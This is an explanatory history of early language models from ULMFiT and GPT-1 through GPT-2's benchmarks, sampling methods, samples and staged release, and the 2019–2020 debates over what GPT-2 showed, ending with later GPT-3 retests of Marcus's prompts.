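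Others had tried adapting a language model in 2015, but their method needed millions of documents on the relevant subject. Howard and Ruder blamed the slow uptake on poor training methods. Their results support this, because they used an ordinary LSTM. Their method, ULMFiT, reduced errors by 18 to 24% on most of their six test sets. With 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews.

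### GPT-1

In June 2018 *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI, combined this approach with a transformer. The model, now known as GPT-1, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers and a window of 512 tokens, most of them words or pieces of words. Each layer has about 7 million parameters, for a total of 85 million across the twelve layers. The vectors for some 40,000 tokens add 31 million, and a few smaller parts bring the total to roughly 117 million.

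The training text was BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure. It was about as large as the One Billion Word Benchmark, on which ELMo was trained, but its sentences were in their original order, so the model could learn from long stretches of connected text. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on 100 passes through the books, and the model reached a perplexity of 18.4 per token. OpenAI listed the computing requirements among the project's drawbacks, since pretraining took a month on eight graphics processors, whereas many earlier approaches involved training small models from scratch on one.

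To adapt GPT-1 to a task, the team wrote each example as a single piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, this was the passage, the question, a separator and one of the answers. They ran the model once for each answer and passed the vector at the last position to a new layer, which gave the answer a score. A softmax then turned the scores into probabilities. Training on the labelled examples adjusted the whole network, and three passes were usually enough. The team also kept some weight on predicting the text itself:

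total loss = task loss + 0.5 × language-model loss

The same network, with only this new layer and the separators added, set records on 9 of 12 test sets. Most of the systems it beat had each been designed for a single kind of task. The table includes two test sets on which another system scored higher.

| Test | Task | Best earlier score | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | choose the right ending for a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
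| RACE | answer questions from school English exams | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| CoLA | judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| SST-2 | tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| RTE | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 61.7 | 56.0 |

The earlier record on SST-2 belonged to a byte-level recurrent network of the same general type as the one with the sentiment neuron. RTE has only about 2,500 examples.

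Radford and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. GPT-1 averaged 74.7 across eight test sets, compared with 69.1 for an LSTM trained in the same way and 59.9 for a transformer without pretraining. Learning to predict text therefore contributed more than the choice of network did. The LSTM had only one layer, so its simplicity may explain part of the 5.6-point gap.

Other tests used GPT-1 before it had trained on any labelled examples. To classify a film review, the team added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". To answer an exam question, they picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Scores on these tests rose steadily during pretraining. This was early evidence that a model gains some ability at other tasks as its predictions improve, and that it can do so gradually.

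The GPT-1 paper contains no text written by the model, and its conclusions rest entirely on task results. Like any language model, GPT-1 could generate text, but its writing was unimpressive. Someone who followed the field by reading samples would have had little reason to notice it, and would have missed the evidence that pretraining on ordinary books helps with exam questions, grammar and story endings. When GPT-2 appeared eight months later with the same basic design and much better prose, that reader would have had no recent samples to compare it with.

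## GPT-2, 2019: what it was, what it scored and where it failed

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which described it as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with over ten times the parameters and training text. OpenAI also published a paper, mostly about test scores, and a few samples of GPT-2's writing. The samples are harder to interpret than the scores because OpenAI picked them by hand and because the method used to draw words from a model's probabilities greatly affects how the text reads.

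### What changed from GPT-1

| | GPT-1, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1,542 million |
| Layers | 12 | 48 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 768 | 1,600 |
| Window | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Vocabulary | about 40,000 tokens | 50,257 tokens |
| Training text | over 7,000 unpublished books | 8 million web pages |
| Training on each task | yes | none |

The design barely changed. A layer's parameters grow with the square of the vector length, so each layer has about 31 million instead of 7 million, and the 48 layers together have nearly 1.5 billion. Radford and colleagues made two small adjustments for the extra depth. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so the totals tend to grow with each layer. To offset this, the team multiplied the starting weights of these layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of additions. They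 also moved the step that keeps the numbers in a steady range from the end of each block to its beginning.

The new vocabulary starts from the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, and adds strings of bytes that often occur together. GPT-2 can therefore give a probability to any text without a token for "unknown", so OpenAI could test it on any existing data set.

OpenAI trained four versions, which it reported as having 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) corrects the first three counts to 124, 355 and 774 million. The smallest version has the same design as GPT-1, apart from the changes above. All four learned from the same text, so comparing them gives some idea of how much size mattered.

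The training text, WebText, was the other big change. Radford and colleagues wanted text of every kind, but in early experiments they found that much of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, was unintelligible. Instead, they used Reddit votes as a filter, collecting pages linked from posts with at least 3 karma, a score based on those votes. This gave them 45 million links from before the end of 2017. After removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

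They hoped that such varied text would contain examples of useful tasks. One WebText page quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" Predicting the last word of that sentence takes a little knowledge of French.

### Predicting text from unfamiliar sources

Radford and colleagues tested all four versions zero-shot, with no training on the test sets' own training text. Lower is better, except for accuracy.

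| Test set | Measure | Earlier record | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1,542M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | perplexity | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
| LAMBADA | accuracy, % | 59.23 | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | accuracy, % | 85.7 | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 |
| Children's Book Test, names | accuracy, % | 82.3 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.05 |
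| WikiText-2 | perplexity | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| Penn Treebank | perplexity | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
| enwik8 (Wikipedia) | bits per byte | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| text8 (Wikipedia) | bits per character | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-103 | perplexity | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word | perplexity | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

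The largest version beat the earlier record on seven of the eight sets. The biggest gain was on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. People need at least 50 tokens of context to get the word right, so a model that uses only the last few words does badly. GPT-2 lowered perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6, an improvement of 3.5 bits per word. However, the old record dated from 2016, and the smallest version of GPT-2 achieved 1.5 bits of that improvement, so the new training text probably mattered a good deal, along with the size.

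GPT-2 initially predicted the last word of LAMBADA passages correctly 52.66% of the time. Most of its wrong guesses were reasonable continuations that couldn't end the sentence. When the researchers ruled out very common words such as "the", accuracy rose to 63.24%, compared with over 95% for people.

GPT-2 improved on the earlier record by 0.38 bits per word on the Penn Treebank but by only 0.07 on WikiText-103. It missed the record only on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was nearly twice that of Transformer-XL, a difference of 0.95 bits per word. It was also well behind the LSTM of 2016 there. Radford and colleagues suggested this was likely because the benchmark has the largest training set of the eight, which gave specialised models plenty of matching text to learn from, and because its sentences are shuffled, so GPT-2 could not benefit from its long window. GPT-2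 easily beat the specialised models on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, which have far smaller training sets.

Each increase in size lowered the loss on every set. On the Penn Treebank, the three increases lowered it by 0.48, 0.23 and 0.17 bits per word. The largest version showed no sudden improvement, although it was the only one to break the record on WikiText-103. Radford and colleagues report that its predictions on held-out web pages were still improving with more training.

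WebText, the training text, contained 8 million web pages and might have included some of the test material. The researchers checked what share of the eight-word sequences in six of the test sets also occurred in WebText. The average was 3.2%, less than the 5.9% that these test sets shared with their own training sets. Removing every LAMBADA passage with any overlap raised perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7, so copying explains very little of the LAMBADA result.

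### Reading, translating, summarising and answering

GPT-2's scores on other tasks were mostly poor, though some were surprisingly good for a model that had not been trained on those tasks. The researchers set each task by writing the beginning of a text that GPT-2 could complete only by doing the task.

GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension. In the CoQA test, a model reads a passage and a conversation about it, then answers the next question. GPT-2 scored 55 for how closely its words matched people's answers. Three of four baseline systems did no better, though they had trained on over 127,000 examples. People score 89, and a system trained for the task came close. Some of GPT-2's success came from shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. When a passage said that a woman lived in Sweden, GPT-2 answered that she lived in Stockholm.

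GPT-2 also did well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it is too large", "it" has to be the trophy. GPT-2 was right 70.7% of the time, compared with an earlier record of 63.7% and over 92% for people. But the test has only 273 questions, so the gain over the earlier record was about 19 questions.

To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 several pairs of English and French sentences, then a new sentence to translate. They called this zero-shot despite the examples in the prompt. From English to French it scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5, far below the 33.5 of the best system that had learned without translated examples. Even this surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove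 foreign-language pages from WebText, which contained only about 10 megabytes of French. One French sentence was about a man whose free hernia operation would let him work again. GPT-2 wrote that "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel". The English is nearly fluent, but the meaning is wrong, presumably because *travailler*, "to work", looks like "travel".

To get a summary from GPT-2, OpenAI added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. The results look like summaries but get details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. On ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human summary, GPT-2 averaged 21.4. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and the first three scored 31.6. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so it had at least learned what usually follows those letters.

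GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest version. Systems that could search for documents answered 30 to 50% correctly. The questions are hard to answer from memory. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, got 14 out of 100, according to a footnote. GPT-2's probabilities were a useful guide to its accuracy. On the 1% of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability, it was right 63% of the time. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, with 83% probability, but wrongly named California as the largest American state by area, with 59%.

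Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was far from usable in practice. Its scores were evidence that a model trained only to predict text learns something about many tasks, but weaker evidence that it learns any of them well.

### How the choice of word affects the text

The obvious decoding rules, or ways of picking each token from the model's probabilities, work badly.

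One way to choose each token is to take the most likely one every time. In the toy model of word pairs, a program that does this and breaks ties alphabetically picks "cat" after "the", then "chased", then "the" again, and repeats "the cat chased" forever. Having the earlier text in its window makes this problem worse for GPT-2. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that each time a phrase is repeated, GPT-2 gives a higher probability to repeating it again.

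Beam search, a standard method in translation, extends several candidate texts at once and returns the one with the highest total probability. It has the same weakness. When the researchers used it to continue a story about unicorns, GPT-2 generated the name of a Mexican university and then repeated it over and over.

The other obvious rule is pure sampling, the random draws that the toy model used in the first section. It avoids loops, but the text drifts into nonsense because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, and these add up. If they total just 1% at each step, the chance of avoiding all of them for 200 tokens is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. As with infini-gram, one odd word can make the rest of the text go wrong. Continuing the same unicorn story, pure sampling produced talking cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a Professor Chuperas Omwell.

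A remedy is to cut off the unlikely tokens and sample from the rest:

P′(x) = P(x) / (total probability of the tokens kept)

Top-k sampling chooses each token from a fixed number of candidates, the k most likely. OpenAI used k = 40 for its published samples. But the number of reasonable continuations varies. Suppose that after "a cup of", "tea" has a probability of 0.60 and "coffee" 0.35. Top-40 sampling still keeps 38 other tokens, some of them absurd. After "she walked over to the", hundreds of nouns would be reasonable, but top-40 sampling excludes most of them.

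Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, it would keep only "tea" and "coffee" in the first case, rescaling their probabilities to 0.63 and 0.37, and would keep hundreds of nouns in the second.

They compared the rules by using each to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The table gives the perplexity of that text under GPT-2. HUSE measures quality and variety together, using people's ratings and the model's probabilities, and higher scores are better.

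| Rule | Perplexity of the text | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text by people | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Likeliest token | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

People's writing is far less predictable than the text GPT-2 rates most probable. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. Nucleus sampling came close to human text on all the measures, though top-k did nearly as well with a large enough k. Both methods cut off unlikely tokens entirely, which would have brought their HUSE scores close to zero, so the researchers mixed in some pure sampling when they generated the text for that test.

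*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical reason why cutting off unlikely tokens works. GPT-2 calculates 50,257 scores from a vector of only 1,600 numbers, so it cannot represent every possible pattern of probabilities, and some impossible tokens end up with a small probability. The paper proves that a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could actually come next.

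Part of GPT-2's visible fluency therefore came from the sampling rule. The same model with the same loss produced a repeated university name, a passage about Bolivian cattle or a readable story, depending on how the program chose each word. The rule whose output looks best to readers may not be the one that best matches human writing. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which people found top-k text harder to recognise as machine-written than nucleus or pure samples. But a simple program that counted words and word pairs detected the largest model's top-40 samples with 93% accuracy and its pure samples with only 74%.

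Older systems seldom had this help, so comparing their samples with GPT-2's is somewhat unfair. But a sampling rule can choose only among continuations to which the model already assigns a high probability. Top-40 sampling would not change the toy model's output, because no word in that model has more than four possible successors.

### The unicorn sample

OpenAI's best-known sample continues a two-sentence prompt, written by a person, about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 wrote nine paragraphs in the style of a news report and stayed on the subject of the unicorns throughout. The third paragraph introduces Dr Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist with a university post, and later paragraphs quote him as "Pérez". The report covers the discovery, the animals' behaviour and theories of their origin in a sensible order. The last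 paragraph returns to the unicorns' English, mentioned in the prompt over 300 words earlier. None of the n-gram or recurrent samples in the previous sections kept up a subject and a named character like this.

The details often contradict each other. The scientist names the animals after their "distinctive horn", but the next sentence describes them as "four-horned". They are new to science, yet their discovery solves a mystery of almost two centuries. Their English is perfect at first and later only "fairly regular". They may descend from "a lost race of people", which becomes "a lost alien race" in a later paragraph. Another possible origin is a meeting between a human and a unicorn before human civilisation, and Pérez says such incidents seem to be quite common in South America.

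The whole article fits easily into GPT-2's context window, so lack of access to the earlier text can't explain these mistakes. The contradictory words "four-horned" and "unicorns" are almost next to each other. GPT-2's article stays consistent in its subject, names and news-report form much more than in its facts.

The sample was the best of ten tries. OpenAI acknowledged choosing which samples to show, and its post gives the number of tries for the others too. An acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each, an essay on the American Civil War took five, and a battle scene from *The Lord of the Rings* took one. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on subjects common in its training text, and did worse on technical ones.

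The battle scene has the same strengths and weaknesses as the unicorn article. Scott Alexander, in the Slate Star Codex post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, praised its overall shape, with an attack, a battle, speeches and suitable characters, but called the details "a mess". Gimli, a dwarf, addresses somebody else as "dwarf". He is among the first to charge but is later described as having taken no part in the fighting. There are also two Rings.

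The paper includes unselected samples in which the smallest and largest versions continue the same text using the same top-40 rule. These are better evidence of what size contributed. One text gives short biographies of soldiers in the American Civil War and breaks off partway through the life of a deserter, William Collins. The smallest version makes Collins an engineer, sends him "home to England", ends the document and starts a news story about Moscow and Syria. The largest finishes Collins's story and goes on to the next soldier in the same format. But in its continuation, Collins is sentenced to be shot yet remains on active duty, and the next soldier joins the Army at about age seven.

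Copying does not seem to explain this fluency, though it may explain that of Goldberg's imitation Shakespeare. Radford and colleagues found that in most of GPT-2's samples, less than 1% of the eight-word sequences occurred in WebText. For real web articles outside the training text, the median was 2.6%. GPT-2 could reproduce the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but that speech occurs about 40 times in WebText.

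### Two sets of Reddit bots

Two projects used an old and a new method for nearly the same task. In 2015 a Reddit administrator known as Deimorz set up SubredditSimulator, a forum where only programs could post. Each bot imitated one of Reddit's discussion boards, using a Markov chain built from that board's posts. The Daily Dot's *Behold the recursive weirdness of a subreddit made entirely of bots* (2015) quotes a long title from the bot for crazy ideas. It begins "Open a pizzeria that only serves food made by two different parasites" and moves on to the solar system, explosions near a soda fountain and delivery by pneumatic tube. Each phrase makes some sense, but the title changes subject every few words. The bots replied to each other's posts without addressing their content.

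SubSimulatorGPT2 followed in 2019. Its creator explains in *What is this?* that each bot was a copy of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, trained further on up to about 500,000 comments from one board. To generate a reply, the program gave the bot the original post and the comment to be answered. Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) quotes a thread titled "There is nothing wrong with buying a used car", but the post opens with "I don't think it's right to just buy a used car." Another bot replies, "That's the dumbest thing I have ever read."

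The GPT-2 bots could hold a recognisable argument, although the first of them contradicted its own title. The Markov bots' text rarely stayed on one subject for long. The GPT-2 bots' text became less coherent further down a thread, so their creator limited the depth of replies.

As with Gwern's poems, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network's design. GPT-2 had trained on 40 gigabytes of other text before training on any comments, and its prompts included the conversation so far. Journalists also chose the examples because they were funny, so the examples don't show what a typical thread was like.

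### What readers believed

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories, and Solaiman and colleagues published the results. They gave the three larger versions the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Each version wrote 300 continuations, and a program removed advertisements and other debris, but nobody selected the best. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average scores on a scale from 1 to 10 were:

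| Parameters | Credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Only the first increase was statistically significant, though the largest version received slightly more perfect credibility scores, 19 compared with 14. Loss continued to fall over the same range of sizes, so the last doubling in size may have affected readers' judgments less than it affected the loss. But the researchers ran the surveys one after another with different people, and 200 readers per model are too few to detect a small difference reliably.

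The scores also depended more on whether a story seemed plausible than on whether it was accurate. Many readers said they couldn't follow a logical thread, and some explained away the errors they noticed. One of the smallest model's stories described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but nobody said they thought a machine had written the text. In an earlier survey, people found hand-picked stories from the two larger models about as credible as the real article, at around 75%. A reader's trust in a short news story is therefore weak evidence of what else the model can do.

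OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released the four versions in stages. The smallest came out in February 2019, the next in May, the third in August and the largest in November. The delay gave OpenAI time to look for misuse and others time to prepare. OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums but little sign that anyone was carrying it out, though it acknowledged that skilled groups would be hard to observe. Holding back the model did not stop others from building similar ones. By August a student in Munich had made one but decided not to publish it, and students at Brown University had published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

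In December 2019, a month after the full release of GPT-2, the BBC published about 650 computer-written stories in English on the British general election. According to Montfort, the BBC used templates filled in by fixed rules instead of a language model, to make sure the stories were accurate.

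## How GPT-2 was read as evidence, 2019 to 2020

GPT-2 could stay on one subject for several paragraphs while getting the details wrong. People who wrote about it in 2019 and 2020 disagreed widely about what this showed. Some saw the beginnings of general ability, others saw a trick of style, and a few thought they had learned more about readers or grammar than about machines. Most of them made claims specific enough to check against later models.

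### Skills as by-products of prediction

In the week after OpenAI's announcement, Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that modelling language requires modelling the world. GPT-2 had learned only which words tend to go together in texts about the American Civil War, but in his view this had grown into a rudimentary understanding of the war. In a second post, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", he noted that GPT-2 could translate and summarise a little, though OpenAI had not trained it to do either. If such skills arise as by-products of prediction, a model that predicts better should have more of them.

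Alexander tied this to a theory that the brain, too, is mainly a prediction machine. Having the concept of a bird helps it predict whether a chirping noise will continue. He also used the theory to suggest why GPT-2's stories read like dreams. A dreaming brain keeps predicting without correction from the senses, and GPT-2 has no outside check after the prompt. But he also offered a simpler explanation, that bad prediction may just read this way because keeping characters and facts straight could be the hardest part of predicting text.

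If the simpler explanation is right, contradictions should become rarer as prediction improves, and the tests described below largely support this. The by-product argument has also held up. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, although it was trained only to predict text. Neither result is much evidence about the brain, since a program might get skills from prediction whether or not people do.

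On the forum LessWrong, somebody asked that February how far GPT-2 should change estimates of when very capable AI would arrive. One respondent added hardly any probability to its arriving within the next year. They grouped GPT-2 with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, and argued that neither really reasoned about the consequences of actions, and that both got surprising results from simpler tricks and a lot of computation. GPT-2's trick, they argued, relied on "the very Markovian nature of human writing". But they expected very capable AI sooner than before, because one new method for reasoning, combined with this much computation, might be enough. A second respondent advised against trusting demonstrations, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how good GPT-2 was. Somebody replied that hand-picking samples could not explain its benchmark records.

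The forecast for the following year was right but easy to make. The expectation of a new method looks more impressive. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) describes the newer "reasoning models" as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, which do better partly because they can check their own work. That is close to the combination the answer described, though it took more than five years to arrive.

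### A giant Markov chain

The n-gram models of earlier decades used only the last few words and could not stay on a subject. This is evidence against calling text "Markovian", if that means the last few words are enough to continue it well. Alexander insisted that GPT-2 was "not just some Markov chain" guessing from the last word or the last ten. A critic in another forum discussion called it a giant Markov chain, or a compressed lookup table. The two descriptions are compatible because a Markov chain can be of any size.

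The next step of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, and GPT-2 fits this definition if the state is everything in its window. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one, which produces the next state. With 50,257 possible tokens in each of 1,024 places, the number of states is

50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^4,814

Texts too short to fill the window add only a tiny fraction to this number. By the same reasoning, any model with a fixed window is a Markov chain, however it works inside.

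The toy model in the first section was a table with 11 rows. A table for GPT-2 would need a row for every state. Even a window of 17 tokens would take about 10^80 rows, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No one could fill in the rows by counting, either. GPT-2's training text is roughly 10 billion tokens long, so it contains at most that many different full windows, and nearly all of them occur only once. The table could repeat what came next in a passage copied from the corpus, but the row for practically any other passage would be empty, even if the passage differed by only one word.

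GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and gives usable probabilities for passages that nobody has written before. It uses the same parameters for an enormous number of states, so what it learns from one passage also affects its predictions for others. When the critic calls GPT-2 "compressed", most of what needs explaining is therefore how that compression works. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10^20 entries, but the method children learn at school fits on a page and gives the same answers. Calling GPT-2 a Markov chain doesn't settle whether it had learned any methods of this kind.

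Commenters in a 2019 thread, *Implications of GPT-2*, looked for a problem that would test GPT-2's abilities. One was sure that GPT-2 could not correctly finish "if we sort the list [3,1,2,2] we get [1,". Another replied that the small public version produced lists that were more sorted than not. The first commenter then realised that web pages may contain "2,3" more often than "3,2", so GPT-2 could produce a sorted list from counts of neighbouring numbers alone. The same commenter suggested asking for the median of [9,2,1,6,8] instead, and expected GPT-2 to fail at least a fifth of such questions. This is a better test because finding the median requires comparing all five numbers. A later reply pointed to GPT-3's arithmetic.

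### Readers who skim

Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, wrote about GPT-2's readers. OpenAI's samples all looked normal when she skimmed them, but she found absurdities when she concentrated. In a battle scene based on *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk in the same sentence. A speech by a resurrected Kennedy gives the size of a human brain as about one and a half cubic centimetres. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when they were looking for flaws. Constantin herself noticed the nonsense in a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, but none in one about video games, which didn't. She concluded that GPT-2 could already pass as human with people "on autopilot".

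Constantin also thought that much human talk takes little more thought than this. She cited the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that most of his students learned which words go together and then gave wrong answers when a question depended on the underlying concept. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple mathematical problem. Several commenters disagreed and said they could usually tell from conversation how clever someone was.

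Her evidence is anecdotal, but it agrees with the survey by Kreps and McCain, in which no reader suggested that a machine had written GPT-2's news stories. If she is right, people who skim would first overestimate progress and then underestimate it. They would see a leap in 2019, when the text first looked normal, and then very little improvement, even if later models made far fewer mistakes.

### An old dispute about grammar

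The blogger nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 was relevant to a dispute from the 1980s and 1990s over whether neural networks can learn grammar without built-in rules. Much of the dispute concerned the English past tense. Children who know the rule "add -ed" sometimes apply it to the wrong verb and say "eated". Some early networks produced blends such as "ated", which children seldom say. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus surveyed 21 networks built to model the past tense. He argued that the successful ones had, in effect, a rule that applied to any verb, whether or not their designers had intended it.

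By late 2019 GPT-2 was writing long, well-formed sentences with the right irregular verbs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-2 has rules for combining words in some form, even though nobody can see them in its design, or people don't need such rules merely to write grammatically. Linguists would learn something either way, and Nostalgebraist was annoyed that Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker showed so little interest.

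Pinker had objected that such a program keeps no record of how a sentence began, and so cannot reliably make the end agree with the beginning. This is true of a table of word pairs, which after "the keys to the cabinet" would give a singular verb to match "cabinet". A transformer can use "keys" directly when it predicts the verb. Mitchell wrote in November 2019 that experiments had shown that models similar to GPT-2 had learned certain aspects of English grammar.

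GPT-2 showed that a network can learn a great deal of syntax from text alone, which many people had doubted. This doesn't settle how children learn syntax, because GPT-2 trained on far more words than any child hears. Its results were also inconclusive when the blogger nostalgebraist tried the "wug test", in which a child hears a made-up word and has to form its plural. A year later nostalgebraist withdrew another part of the argument, the claim that the transformer was specially suited to language. OpenAI's research in 2020 had made it seem more likely that LSTMs would also behave like GPT-2 with enough data and computation, and had shown that transformers worked well on images.

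### Marcus's case against GPT-2

Marcus gave his own view of GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He first praised GPT-2 for writing fluently, keeping to its subject and characters, and coping with typing errors, all without hand-written rules about boats or animals. But he argued that it had no understanding of what it wrote. To show this, he gave it short openings that a person can continue correctly only by keeping track of a situation.

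GPT-2 at first appeared to have some knowledge of geography, completing "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek" and naming suitable languages for Rome and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five places that probably appear less often in its training text, and GPT-2 named the right language only for Figueres, in Spain. It also failed a test of logic. Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, it continued that Peter had not known Susan was a ghost. On a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019, its accuracy was about 20.6%.

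Marcus concluded that prediction is not understanding. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had told *The New Yorker* that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people often understand sentences they could not have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day. He also argued that learning from data with almost no built-in knowledge had failed despite every advantage, and that it was time to invest in other approaches. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a hybrid that would combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. Mitchell agreed with his diagnosis, writing that GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever" after it generated the claim that boiling water "turns into iced water".

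The prompts are good evidence that GPT-2 was unreliable, but they are weaker evidence for either conclusion. If a text describes two trophies on a table and then a third being added, "three" is both the right answer and the right next word, so a model that writes "five" has failed at prediction. The example therefore doesn't show that a system could predict well and still not understand. Shakespeare's surprising word choices add little support, because even an ideal predictor would fail to anticipate some words. The prompts also could not establish the second conclusion, because one model's failures don't show what a better predictor built in the same way would do.

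### The same prompts, two and three years later

In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the openings that GPT-2 had failed on. The table shortens both the openings and the continuations.

| Opening | GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2022 | Alexander's verdict on GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, plus another | five | three | right |
| Four plates with a cookie on each | 24 cookies | 4 cookies | right |
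| Keys left in a pub; the speaker goes home | in a little tower in England | in my purse | wrong |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out | drops of beer remain | a third of a litre remains | wrong |
| Drinking a bottle of hydrochloric acid | you get sick of it | you die | right |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | it cramps | it bleeds | unclear |
| Growing up in Mykonos | fluent Creole | fluent Greek | right |
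| Growing up in Trenton, New Jersey | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish | unclear |
| Growing up in Hamburg | fluent English | fluent German | right |

That makes between five and seven out of nine. Alexander also tried similar openings, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had. He thought some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable continuations. Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so a person from Trenton who mentions being fluent in a language may well mean Spanish. When he made clear that he wanted the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 wrote "English".

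*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) had published a second set of failures, from the original GPT-3. In one, somebody drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 adds "You are now dead." Alexander retested six of these failures on the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of 6.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that a retest of past failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. They reran about 80 examples, including past successes. The original GPT-3 had succeeded in 45% of tests, and the newer version succeeded in 50%. The newer version also failed some examples that the original had passed. One example described six frogs on a log, two of which leave before three more join. The 2020 version had correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five.

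The objection is serious for the second round. If a model gives good answers half the time, more or less at random, then retesting six failures will produce at least four good answers about a third of the time without any improvement. The first round is harder to explain by chance. At GPT-2's rate of 20.6%, five or more good answers out of nine would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Both calculations are rough because the prompts differ in difficulty.

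Davis and Marcus also marked strictly, failing one otherwise good answer because it suggested asking a waiter for a fork to eat soup. They acknowledged that the newer version gave fewer bizarre answers and stayed on topic better, an improvement that hardly shows in the percentages.

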